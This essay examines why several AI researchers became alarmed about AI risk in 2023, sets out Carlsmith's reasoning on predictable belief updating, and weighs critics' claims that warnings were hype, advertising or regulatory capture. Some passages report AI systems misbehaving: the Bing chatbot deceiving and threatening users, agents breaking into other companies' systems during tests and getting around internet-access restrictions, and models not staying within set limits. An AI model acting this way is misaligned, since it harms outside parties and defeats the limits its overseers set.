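The other cause was a failed project, described in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), in which Hinton tried to reduce the huge amount of electricity that AI uses. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, so he designed AI that learned more like a brain. It used less energy but worked less well, which made him ask what conventional systems were doing better. His answer, in the abstract of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, is that developers can run many identical copies of a digital network. Each copy studies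 different data, and the copies then average the changes to their connections, so each gains what all have learned. People have to teach each other through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second by Bengio's figure. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton also pointed out that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person. He had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, and now thought 5 to 20 more likely.

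In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, Kim asked about the new systems, and Hofstadter said he had long held that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. ChatGPT still produced nonsense, including a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). But so much of its output made sense that he felt he had to grant it some meaning, and therefore some thought and perhaps a degree of consciousness. He had expected such progress to take hundreds of years. The prospect of machines eclipsing humanity terrified him, though he wasn't sure whether they would destroy us.

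His change of mind was less sudden than it sounded. He had said similar things in private since at least 2014, and once told a room of Google engineers that he was "terrified", but he later criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public. He also considered the new systems unreliable. The Decoder (2023) quotes him as saying it was "a deep mistake" to treat programs with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world.

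| | Progress faster than expected | New argument | Other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | ChatGPT's command of language, GPT-4's reasoning | Digital systems can pool what they learn; nobody knows how to control an AI agent | A book by Stuart Russell, Hinton's lecture |
| Hinton | PaLM's explanation of his joke | Digital learning may be better than the brain's | A colleague, Roger Grosse, urged him to speak out |
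| Hofstadter | Machines' successes at chess, Go, translation and conversation | Networks that pass signals in only one direction can apparently think | An interview in which Hinton partly regretted his life's work |

Faster progress mattered most to all three. Most of the arguments about danger were older than the systems that made them persuasive. Brown reports that Hinton's main worry was that an AI system able to set its own subgoals would seek more control, which is the instrumental convergence hypothesis from Bostrom's book. But Hinton and Bengio had come to expect such systems within their own or their children's lifetimes.

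Colleagues who rejected the old argument had less reason to change their minds. LeCun, who by then led AI research at Meta, told Toronto Life that AI would have no destructive drives unless people built them in. Nick Frosst, Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto laboratory, said that language models only predict the next word and can't "go rogue". Hinton thought this was as silly as saying that a person consists of bits of the animals she has eaten. Although GPT-4 was strong evidence of what AI can do, it could not settle the dispute because it was weak evidence of what a much more capable system would try to do.

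The three scientists also didn't reach their views independently. Bengio adopted Hinton's argument about digital learning, and Hofstadter cited Hinton's regret, so treating their views as three separate pieces of evidence counts some of the same evidence more than once. This overlap isn't enough to call their alarm an information cascade, because Bengio signed the pause letter before Hinton went public, and Hofstadter's fear predated both events. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that people took notice of Hinton because experts so rarely change sides. For the same reason, experts who looked at GPT-4 and kept their old opinions got less attention than their views deserved as evidence.

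### Why so many researchers had dismissed the danger

For most of his career, Bengio found it hard to feel threatened by AI because human-level AI seemed so distant and the systems in his laboratory so incompetent. He expected society to benefit from AI long before any danger arose. He also assumed that human-level systems would work quite differently from existing ones, so designing safety measures for them seemed pointless. Grosse, who works at the University of Toronto like Hinton, told the New Statesman that for most of his 17 years in the field, progress seemed so slow that it "hardly even made sense to talk about human-level AI".

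Earlier forecasts had also failed. In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would match people in nearly every area of intellect within a generation. If anything, the boom of the 2010s made researchers more sceptical, because those who built real products saw how far their systems were from general intelligence.

Worried researchers also risked ridicule. In early 2016, an American think tank gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of technology, to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared fear of extinction by AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, told Toronto Life that when he began to specialise in AI safety, around 2021, he feared it would damage his career and make it harder for his students to find jobs.

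One safety researcher who became a professor around that time remembers students who wanted to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and supervisors who told them it was a waste of time. He says attitudes changed after 2020 for the practical reason that alignment methods helped draw out abilities that were hard to get from language models such as GPT-3. Most of his colleagues came to accept that alignment was a problem but denied that it could cause extinction. In 2021, and more often in 2022, established researchers began to tell him, sometimes through cautious hints, that they feared extinction after all. If his memory is right, worry among researchers was rising before ChatGPT.

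Ridicule can lead people to hide their opinions as well as change them, so part of the rise in 2023 may have been people admitting to a worry they already had. The AI Impacts surveys support this, because the median estimate of the risk was already 5% in 2016, the year of the Luddite Award and Ng's joke about Mars. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds in 2023, but the typical respondent's estimate apparently stayed the same.

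Bengio adds two explanations. Researchers want to believe their work does good, so they look for reassuring arguments. And scientists are trained to avoid claims they can't support, which is a bad habit to carry into decisions about safety. He cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 disagreed about what caution required when a nuclear chain reaction seemed perhaps 10% likely. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

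### Believing in a danger without feeling it

Joe Carlsmith had studied AI risk for more than five years and expected language models to improve fast, but the new ones shook him anyway. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay from May 2023, he suggests that this reaction was a mistake in his reasoning, because he should have learned little from seeing systems he already expected.

He first heard of AI risk in 2013, and he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but he couldn't picture the danger. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing people, and they answered "whirling knives". At the time, he treated his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

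By 2023 Carlsmith trusted that feeling less. Young men who sign up for a war may know that friends will die but not feel it until they reach the trenches. He quotes Katja Grace's remark that whether a danger is abstract is a fact about our minds, and that the Second World War was abstract in 1935. He had also noticed his feelings lagging behind his beliefs in trivial cases. In April 2023, researchers published an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith noticed that the picture of the village made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself, although a year earlier he would have been almost sure that someone would soon build a simulation like it.

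### The limit on how worried one can expect to become

Carlsmith warns against expecting AI to improve but waiting to see it happen before worrying. Suppose someone in 2023 gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then still hypothetical, will be alarmingly intelligent. If it is, she will think a catastrophe 50% likely, and if it isn't, 10%. Her estimate of the risk today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while the danger feels remote, she might say 10%. She will then be far more worried in a few years, even though nothing has happened that she didn't expect.

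A person's credence today must equal her expected future credence, which is the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is higher than her present credence, she already has reason to raise her present credence.

A limit on future changes follows from this. Let p be her credence today, and let q be the chance that it will later reach at least k times p. In those cases her credence will be at least kp, and in all others it will be at least zero, since no probability is negative. The average is therefore at least q × kp. But the average has to equal p, so:

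q × k × p ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

The limit covers the chance that her credence *ever* gets that high, even if it later falls. If she stopped collecting evidence as soon as her credence reached kp, her average final credence would still have to be p, so the same calculation applies.

Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance can therefore give at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 10%. The chance can be that high only if her estimate would otherwise fall to zero. If it would otherwise fall only to 0.5%, the chance of reaching 10% must be about 5%, because 0.053 × 10% + 0.947 × 0.5% ≈ 1%. If she thinks her estimate will quite likely be 10% in ten years, her current 1% is too low.

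The limit is severe for very small numbers. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised effective altruists' estimates, had offered 0.00002%, or one in five million, although he doubted that such estimates make much sense. Anyone who really holds that credence should give at most one chance in ten thousand of ever reaching 0.2%. (People handle such numbers badly. Carlsmith first wrote that 0.00002% was one in five hundred thousand, and the reader who corrected him suggested one in fifty million.)

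The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who is waiting for academic approval. Suppose she would give a catastrophe at least a 1% chance if a journal such as *Nature* published the argument, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will within ten years. Her credence today should then be at least 0.1%.

### A rise in worry that one should expect

Carlsmith argues that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her credence will move, contrary to a common belief. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should expect to become slightly surer when she opens the newspaper. She also has a small chance of becoming much less sure, which keeps the average expected change at zero.

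A sceptic about AI risk should usually expect to become less worried, because she thinks the evidence will prove her right. Carlsmith, who credits Grace with the idea, describes an exception. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, but she thinks she'll probably survive because most waterfalls on this river are harmless. If there is a sign saying "no waterfall", she will see it before she could reach a waterfall. She grows more worried as long as no sign appears, as she could have predicted.

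Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI systems arrive this century, a 5% chance that they cause a catastrophe if they do, and no risk if they don't. The total risk today is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. If the systems arrive, it rises to 5%. A forecaster can say in advance that the risk will probably rise, but she has no reason to say 5% now, because the systems may never arrive.

But the increase is small. If she learns only that the systems have arrived, her credence rises by a factor of 1.25, which is 1 divided by the 0.8 probability she had given to their arrival. The arrival alone can't explain a rise to 20%, so she must either have learned something new about how dangerous the systems are or have underestimated the danger before.

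The exception also requires that she can't tell a dangerous waterfall from a harmless one until she is very close. Carlsmith thinks some evidence about AI will come earlier, for example from experiments that show whether systems deceive people. Someone who expects reassuring evidence of this kind should foresee a smaller rise or none.

### Carlsmith's own estimate

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these imply a risk of about 7.7% if the systems arrive (0.05 ÷ 0.65). Fairly soon after publication, he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be much more frightened than that figure suggested. He more than doubled his estimate.

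The arrival of advanced AI could have raised his estimate only from 5% to 7.7%. To get above 10% with the same 65% chance of arrival, he had to put the risk from such systems above 15%, about twice what his earlier numbers had implied. He made this change mainly by examining his own numbers, and he doesn't claim that new evidence forced it. By his rule, he should have given at most a 50% chance in 2021 that his estimate would ever double. He allows that worrying evidence might justify the increase, but his preferred explanation is that he was wrong.

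Carlsmith raised his estimate because he predicted how afraid he would be, which is a good method only if the fear would be reasonable. A passenger with a phobia of flying can predict that she will feel sure of a crash once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate of the risk today because of that. Carlsmith accepts this, but says he trusts his future self anyway because that person will know more about AI.

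### When a large change of mind is innocent

A sudden rise in worry need not be an error if the person was truly surprised. Suppose a researcher gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk over that period is 2%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 80% after seeing a new model, her estimate of the risk rises eightfold to 16%, although her opinion of how dangerous such AI would be hasn't changed. By her old estimates, the chance of such a large jump was at most one in eight, which is unlikely but possible.

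Bengio's case looks partly like this. He says the new systems' command of language was completely unexpected. Hinton also says he was surprised. Neither had published an earlier probability of catastrophe, so nobody can check whether their views changed by the right amount.

People might still ask whether Bengio and Hinton should have been so surprised. Carlsmith points out that researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, by 2020 at the latest, and that some people he knew had bet on them. A reader on LessWrong replied that the public evidence was also consistent with slow progress. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would have cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, and the reader remembered at least a few people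 arguing that the growth would soon have to stop. The true doubling time was probably 6 to 10 months, and the published scaling laws had understated the returns to computing power. This is a fair defence of people who, like the forecasters who underestimated MATH scores, followed the evidence and got it wrong.

Surprise is a weaker defence of people who knew the argument for danger and put it aside. Bengio had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns of losing control over superhuman AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his work. Time reports that he then had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Carlsmith describes a very similar gap between belief and feeling. Bengio's shorter timelines were a reasonable response to a surprise, but some of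 his concern about losing control was overdue.

Another reader defended predictable updating with an example from macroeconomics. Market forecasts of interest rates seem to move repeatedly in the same direction, and economists have shown that people can revise their forecasts this way without reasoning badly if they are still learning how a slowly changing process works. A forecaster who doesn't know how quickly AI is improving might likewise shorten her timelines five times in a row. Someone looking back will see a pattern, but the forecaster may have had no way to predict her next revision. Carlsmith's rule limits how a person may expect her own beliefs to change, so her record of revisions alone can't show that she broke it.

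Some of the probabilities people state were never carefully considered. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to state the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40, and her questioner accuses her of a ten-billion-fold update on no evidence, when she has only given two careless answers to a silly question. A person who once dismissed AI risk with a tiny number may be in the same position. If she raised her estimate only as far as that number allowed, she would preserve the mistake. Carlsmith thinks she should feel free to say "oops" and move to whatever now seems right.

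### Whether fear of a new model is evidence

Many people became worried in 2023 because ChatGPT or GPT-4 unsettled them. This fear is evidence of danger only if people would be less likely to feel it when AI is going to be safe. Suppose someone starts with a 5% credence that AI will lead to catastrophe. She thinks she would have a 90% chance of finding the new model frightening if catastrophe is coming, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her odds should go from 1:19 to 1.5:19, which raises her credence to about 7%. If she would be equally likely to find the model frightening in both cases, her credence should stay at 5%.

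Much of what impressed people about the new chatbots seems to belong to the second kind. A program that explains jokes or chats like a friend is startling whether or not its successors will seek power. Carlsmith reacted to the simulated village because a picture of it looked lifelike, and he thought this reaction was a mistake. He was more troubled by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to deceive and threaten users in February 2023. That behaviour is closer to what safety researchers fear, though he didn't consider it the most worrying kind of deception.

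Carlsmith's better argument for listening to fear is that it can make a person notice what she already believes. A journalist may have an accurate count of the casualties in a battle, but a soldier who was there knows better what a casualty is. Similarly, encountering a capable AI system may make someone realize that she estimated the risk at 5% without having thought about the question. Her fear is then a reason to redo the estimate, but it doesn't determine the new figure, which could be lower.

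Calm is no more reliable than alarm. Carlsmith notices that people get used to AI very quickly, and that once a machine has done something that used to frighten them, it seems ordinary because their own lives are unchanged. Feelings can also differ from one interview to the next, even when the person's opinion of the danger is much the same. In May 2023, Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months, but in September he told Toronto Life that he hadn't absorbed the danger emotionally.

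### What people with high estimates should expect

The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, because they have a low credence in survival. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance. For her credence in doom to fall to 99%, her credence in survival has to rise a hundredfold, so she can give that at most a 1% chance of happening. Someone who puts doom at 90% can give at most a 20% chance to her credence ever falling to 50%.

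Someone who puts the chance of disaster from AI at 90% should also be able to say what would reassure her. She thinks there is a 10% chance that things will go well, and if they do, she will presumably notice at some point. For example, researchers might learn to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, or several generations of capable systems might show no sign of deceiving anyone. She might insist that no such result would reassure her, because a dangerous system would behave well until it was ready to act. In that case good behaviour is not evidence either way, but she can't then treat every alarming demonstration as confirmation. Carlsmith once overheard a worried researcher say that he would accept evidence for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, which Carlsmith says is "not how it works".

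But she doesn't have to expect her worry to fall soon. Readers of the essay gave examples in which whether it should rise or fall depends entirely on her model of the danger. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until 2050 and none afterwards, the remaining risk was about 24% in 2023 and will be about 10% in 2040, so she should worry less every year. If she instead expects progress to stall before AI becomes dangerous, but thinks disaster is certain if it doesn't, she should worry more with every year that progress continues.

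Day-to-day changes of mood are harder to fit into the theory. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument seems oddly specific. A reader worked out what the rule implies for someone whose estimate of the risk swings between 20% and 30%. The chance of a rise from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3. A fall from 30% to 20% raises the person's credence in safety from 70% to 80%, so its chance is at most 7/8. The chance of ten such rises and falls is at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about half a percent. Anyone who expects to swing like this every month should probably settle on a number in between. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days.

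### Whether later models produced the pattern

Carlsmith predicted that people would keep being shocked into worry by models they could have seen coming. Hinton may be an example. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* describes a 2025 interview in which he sounded more concerned than he had two years earlier and said he hadn't expected AI to get so far in only 40 years. But he was comparing the present with the time when he worked out how to make a computer work more like a brain, not with 2023. Whether he repeated the mistake depends on what he expected in 2023 of the models of 2025, and he had already said in 2023 that AI might overtake people within five years.

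The survey evidence is mixed. In the AI Impacts survey, the median risk estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, while timelines shortened by only five years. This is roughly what Carlsmith feared, but a modest change in opinion could have caused the jump, and under his rule even a careful person can double her estimate up to half of the time. In Pew's polls, by contrast, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between August 2023 and June 2025, even though models improved over those two years.

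These surveys also use a new sample each time and don't include a question about how worried respondents expect to be later. A direct test would be to ask people before a major release how capable they think the model will be and how worried they would be if they were right, then survey the same people afterward. Those who predicted the model's capabilities correctly but still became much more worried would have made Carlsmith's mistake.

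## The charge that warnings about AI are themselves hype

Carlsmith thought that people had become worried about AI later than they should have, but many critics of the 2023 warnings thought the worry was a by-product of the industry's own publicity. These critics tended to make several accusations at once. They said that people who warn about AI repeat its sellers' claims about how powerful it is, which is known as criti-hype, and that companies call their products dangerous to market them. They also accused large companies of shaping the law to burden their rivals, a form of regulatory capture, and said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

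Any of these accusations can be true while the others are false. For example, a company can profit from a correct warning, and a scientist with nothing to sell can distract a government by accident.

### People who repeat the seller's claims

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 post. Vice's *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* discussed the post and summed up the idea as people telling you a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. Vinsel also criticizes academics who have nothing to sell. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote in 2024 that researchers who publicly condemn the harms of technology often go on to study the latest fashionable invention, which hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect the products that are hurting people.

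In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied Vinsel's word to the pause letter. They objected that the Future of Life Institute had cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They argued that a high score on an exam designed for humans is poor evidence that a model is useful in real work. For each danger in the letter, they also named a harm they considered more real.

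| Danger in the letter | Present harm, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|
| Floods of propaganda | People trust chatbots too much. The news site CNET drafted 77 articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 |
| The loss of all jobs | Companies use artists' work without payment, and workers earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT |
| Loss of control of civilisation | Attackers can make chatbots leak confidential data, and could hijack AI assistants |

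Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues replied to the letter in DAIR (2023), a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that exaggerating what a chatbot can do is itself harmful, because it leads users to trust the chatbot's answers and makes the software look responsible for decisions its builders made. The letter had cited their *Stochastic Parrots* paper in support, and Gebru protested, in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, that the paper made nearly the opposite point. The paper had named the claim of "human-competitive intelligence" as one of the biggest harms of language models.

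A critic who makes the charge of criti-hype has to show that the claim about ability is false. Pointing out that a company also makes the claim isn't enough, because sellers sometimes tell the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor had a good case about the exams, since passing the bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer. But the institute had also claimed that AI was improving quickly, and the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had expected too little progress. A critic who assumes that every impressive result is sales talk will underclaim what AI can do.

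Some warnings about AI don't depend on its sellers' claims about how powerful it is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how people might use language models and biological design tools to make weapons. An AI system could help with that without being all-powerful or wanting anything.

Gebru and Bender's claim about trust is a plausible but largely untested explanation of the fear of extinction. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that describing AI in human terms may make imagined machine minds seem vivid, but that nobody has yet established how much it contributes.

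Vinsel has a more general reason for ignoring distant dangers. In the abstract of *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he argues that futurists and analysts have such a bad record of predicting the effects of technology that people should concentrate on the present. But that record is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident predictions that nothing terrible will happen.

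### Danger as advertising

The signatories of the extinction statement in May 2023 included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Alex Hanna and Bender's Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, dismissed such warnings in its subtitle as "glorified press releases".

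According to this charge, if a product might end civilisation, it must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors and customers want it. Narayanan and Kapoor added that fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had given such fear as one of its reasons for publishing very little about how it built GPT-4.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the link with investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading. But they think ChatGPT explains both, because it attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. They also note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. Warning people that your product might kill them is an odd sales method, and it invites regulation. (A critic might reply that Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future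 of Life Institute.)

They show that nobody has demonstrated the marketing effect, but it may still exist. Better evidence would be internal documents in which staff plan a warning as publicity, or an experiment in which investors offer more for a company after reading its warnings. It would also be telling if a company talked freely about extinction but hid the everyday defects that drive customers away.

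The timing suggests that marketing is not the whole explanation. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, described the 2023 statement as a "coming out" for industry leaders who had been worried in private. Many signatories were academics with no AI product to advertise.

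Critics also disagreed about which companies the warnings were supposed to help. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the pause letter helped AI developers by portraying them as "creators of otherworldly tools". Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, thought it would hurt OpenAI, because a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would give its competitors six months to catch up, including companies where some of the signatories worked. Elon Musk, who signed, had registered his own AI company the month the letter came out, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Both effects are possible. But if critics can find a commercial motive whether a proposal helps the market leader or hurts it, finding one is weak evidence of why people signed.

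### Rules that burden rivals

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the capture charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old comparison with the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's account, the sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government licensed a few large companies and kept out start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can download and modify.

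Andrew Ng came to a similar view that year. In *Existential risk?*, a letter to his readers, he doubted that AI could cause extinction but said he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind and was talking to people who disagreed. In October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

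Economists have good reason to take this possibility seriously, because obeying a rule often costs the same whatever a company's size. A licence that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. The large company might well welcome the rule, even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

The effect reverses if the rule applies only to the largest systems, so the details of a proposal are better evidence than a company's general support for regulation. When Altman asked the United States Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he said the rules shouldn't slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. A year later, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Meta opposed it.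 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because of the burden on the state's AI companies and partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller models.

Records of private lobbying point the same way. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the law they were drafting, a label that would have brought stricter duties. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it had wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors. The lobbying does support a different suspicion, that companies call for regulation in general and then resist the particular rules that would cost them money. The case for regulatory capture would be stronger if a company backed rules that imposed high fixed costs on everyone and opposed rules that applied only to itself.

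### What companies do when caution is expensive

A company gives up almost nothing by signing a statement about AI risk. Giving up money or a lead over its competitors because of its own warnings is better evidence that it believes them.

OpenAI paused or delayed work on its models several times in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because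 the model hadn't reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

That February, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, dropping its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from a new version of its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This seems to count against the view that Anthropic means what it says, because it had made the promise when keeping it was easy. But a company that sincerely fears AI might refuse to stop alone if it thinks a less careful competitor would take its place. And on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

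Such an act is better evidence of a company's sincerity if an insincere company would have been unlikely to do the same. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. She guesses that after an embarrassing break-in, a sincere company would pause 80% of the time and an insincere one 50% of the time, since even an insincere company has to think about lawsuits and angry politicians. A pause should then raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to about 62%. She might put the chances of a pause without any incident at 30% for a sincere company and 3% for an insincere one, in which case such a pause should raise her confidence to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's pauses clearly belong with those made after an incident.

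OpenAI's pauses suggest the company thought its current agents could do serious damage outside its control. This is a narrower belief than the one in the extinction statement, and an executive could hold it and still think extinction absurd. The pauses are harder to reconcile with the idea that talk of danger is *only* advertising, because a company that delays its best product loses sales.

### When a speaker's motive matters

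Someone can accept everything the critics say about the motives behind AI warnings and still think the risk is real, just as a roofer who wants to be paid for a repair may be right that the roof leaks. Narayanan separated the question of motive from the question of risk in a tweet that Techdirt quoted. He called the fears in the pause letter "valid long-term concerns", but said that people had repeatedly used them to draw attention away from present harms.

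Motive does matter when we can't check a claim ourselves and have to rely on a person's word. As with fear of a new model, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. For example, a reader might give an AI catastrophe a 5% chance. If an independent scientist would warn her 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the scientist's warning should raise her estimate to about 14%. If an executive who benefits from alarm would warn her 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the executive's warning should raise her estimate from 5% to only about 6%.

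A self-serving warning about AI shouldn't lower a listener's estimate of the risk. It would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn of a danger that doesn't exist than of one that does. People who discover that a warning is self-serving often mistakenly conclude that the danger is imaginary.

The discount also applies only to testimony. If a company publishes an experiment that outsiders can repeat, or an argument that anyone can follow, its motive is a reason to check the work carefully but no longer matters once they have checked it. The discount doesn't apply to people who have nothing to gain, either. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google so that he could speak freely. Even some prominent critics accept that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere.

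Sceptics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would have to obey the rules he opposes. Ng ran an AI education company and a fund that builds AI companies. Nick Clegg warned in 2023 that speculative predictions might crowd out nearer problems. He was then president of global affairs at Meta, which was giving its models away for others to build on and stood to lose from limits on open release. By the test above, their reassurances deserve little weight as testimony. But a speaker's interests don't make a claim wrong, whether it is Andreessen's economic argument or the extinction statement that Altman backed.

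Academics and campaigners also have interests at stake, though smaller ones. Researchers on both sides compete for grants, and a reputation for warning about AI or for debunking such warnings can sell books. Commercial interest also predicts people's opinions less well than the critics imply. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement, while Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, helped write one of the best-known essays against it.

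### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published the essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in Noema magazine in 2023. They grant that extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible but consider it very unlikely. They object to making it a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want all research on it to stop.

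Their argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one danger isn't available for another. People also take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a dramatic topic can take over a debate. Some policies might also conflict. A ban on releasing AI models openly could help stop a rogue system from spreading, but it would also make the models harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect monopolies.

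Richards and colleagues also think that work on present harms reduces the risk of extinction, because a rogue AI would need things that people can withhold, such as autonomous weapons or a fully automated supply of energy and computer chips. But work on extinction may do nothing for someone refused a loan by a biased program.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute this asymmetry. They point out that a superintelligent system might get past the later checkpoints by making money on financial markets or manipulating people. They also give an example of a real conflict between priorities. Removing biased and toxic material from training data might help with present harms, but on some accounts of the extinction risk it would do nothing to reduce that risk.

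Richards and colleagues compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison works against someone who says that any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs everything else, but not against someone who puts the risk at 5%, because people routinely take precautions against far less likely dangers. So how much attention people think the risk deserves depends heavily on how likely they think extinction is.

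Whether people are being distracted is nevertheless a factual question, and for most of 2023 both sides asserted their views without evidence. Late that year, someone who worked in AI governance and was closer to the AI safety community than to its critics collected the available data and published an analysis on a forum. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on this analysis.

It covered government policy first. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, called it quite comprehensive. The British summit at Bletchley fitted the distraction theory better. Three of its four round tables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had explained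 that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms.

The analyst then used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized fluctuation) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These results show cause and effect only if no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, an assumption the analyst admitted was unrealistic. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, since most people who make them aren't thinking about AI.

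Critics of the extinction warnings gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during the alarm as before it. They also kept raising money. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants in 2023 to groups that work on present harms, including Gebru's institute, and in November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. Foundations may have decided on some of the grants before the spring, though, and can take months to change their priorities.

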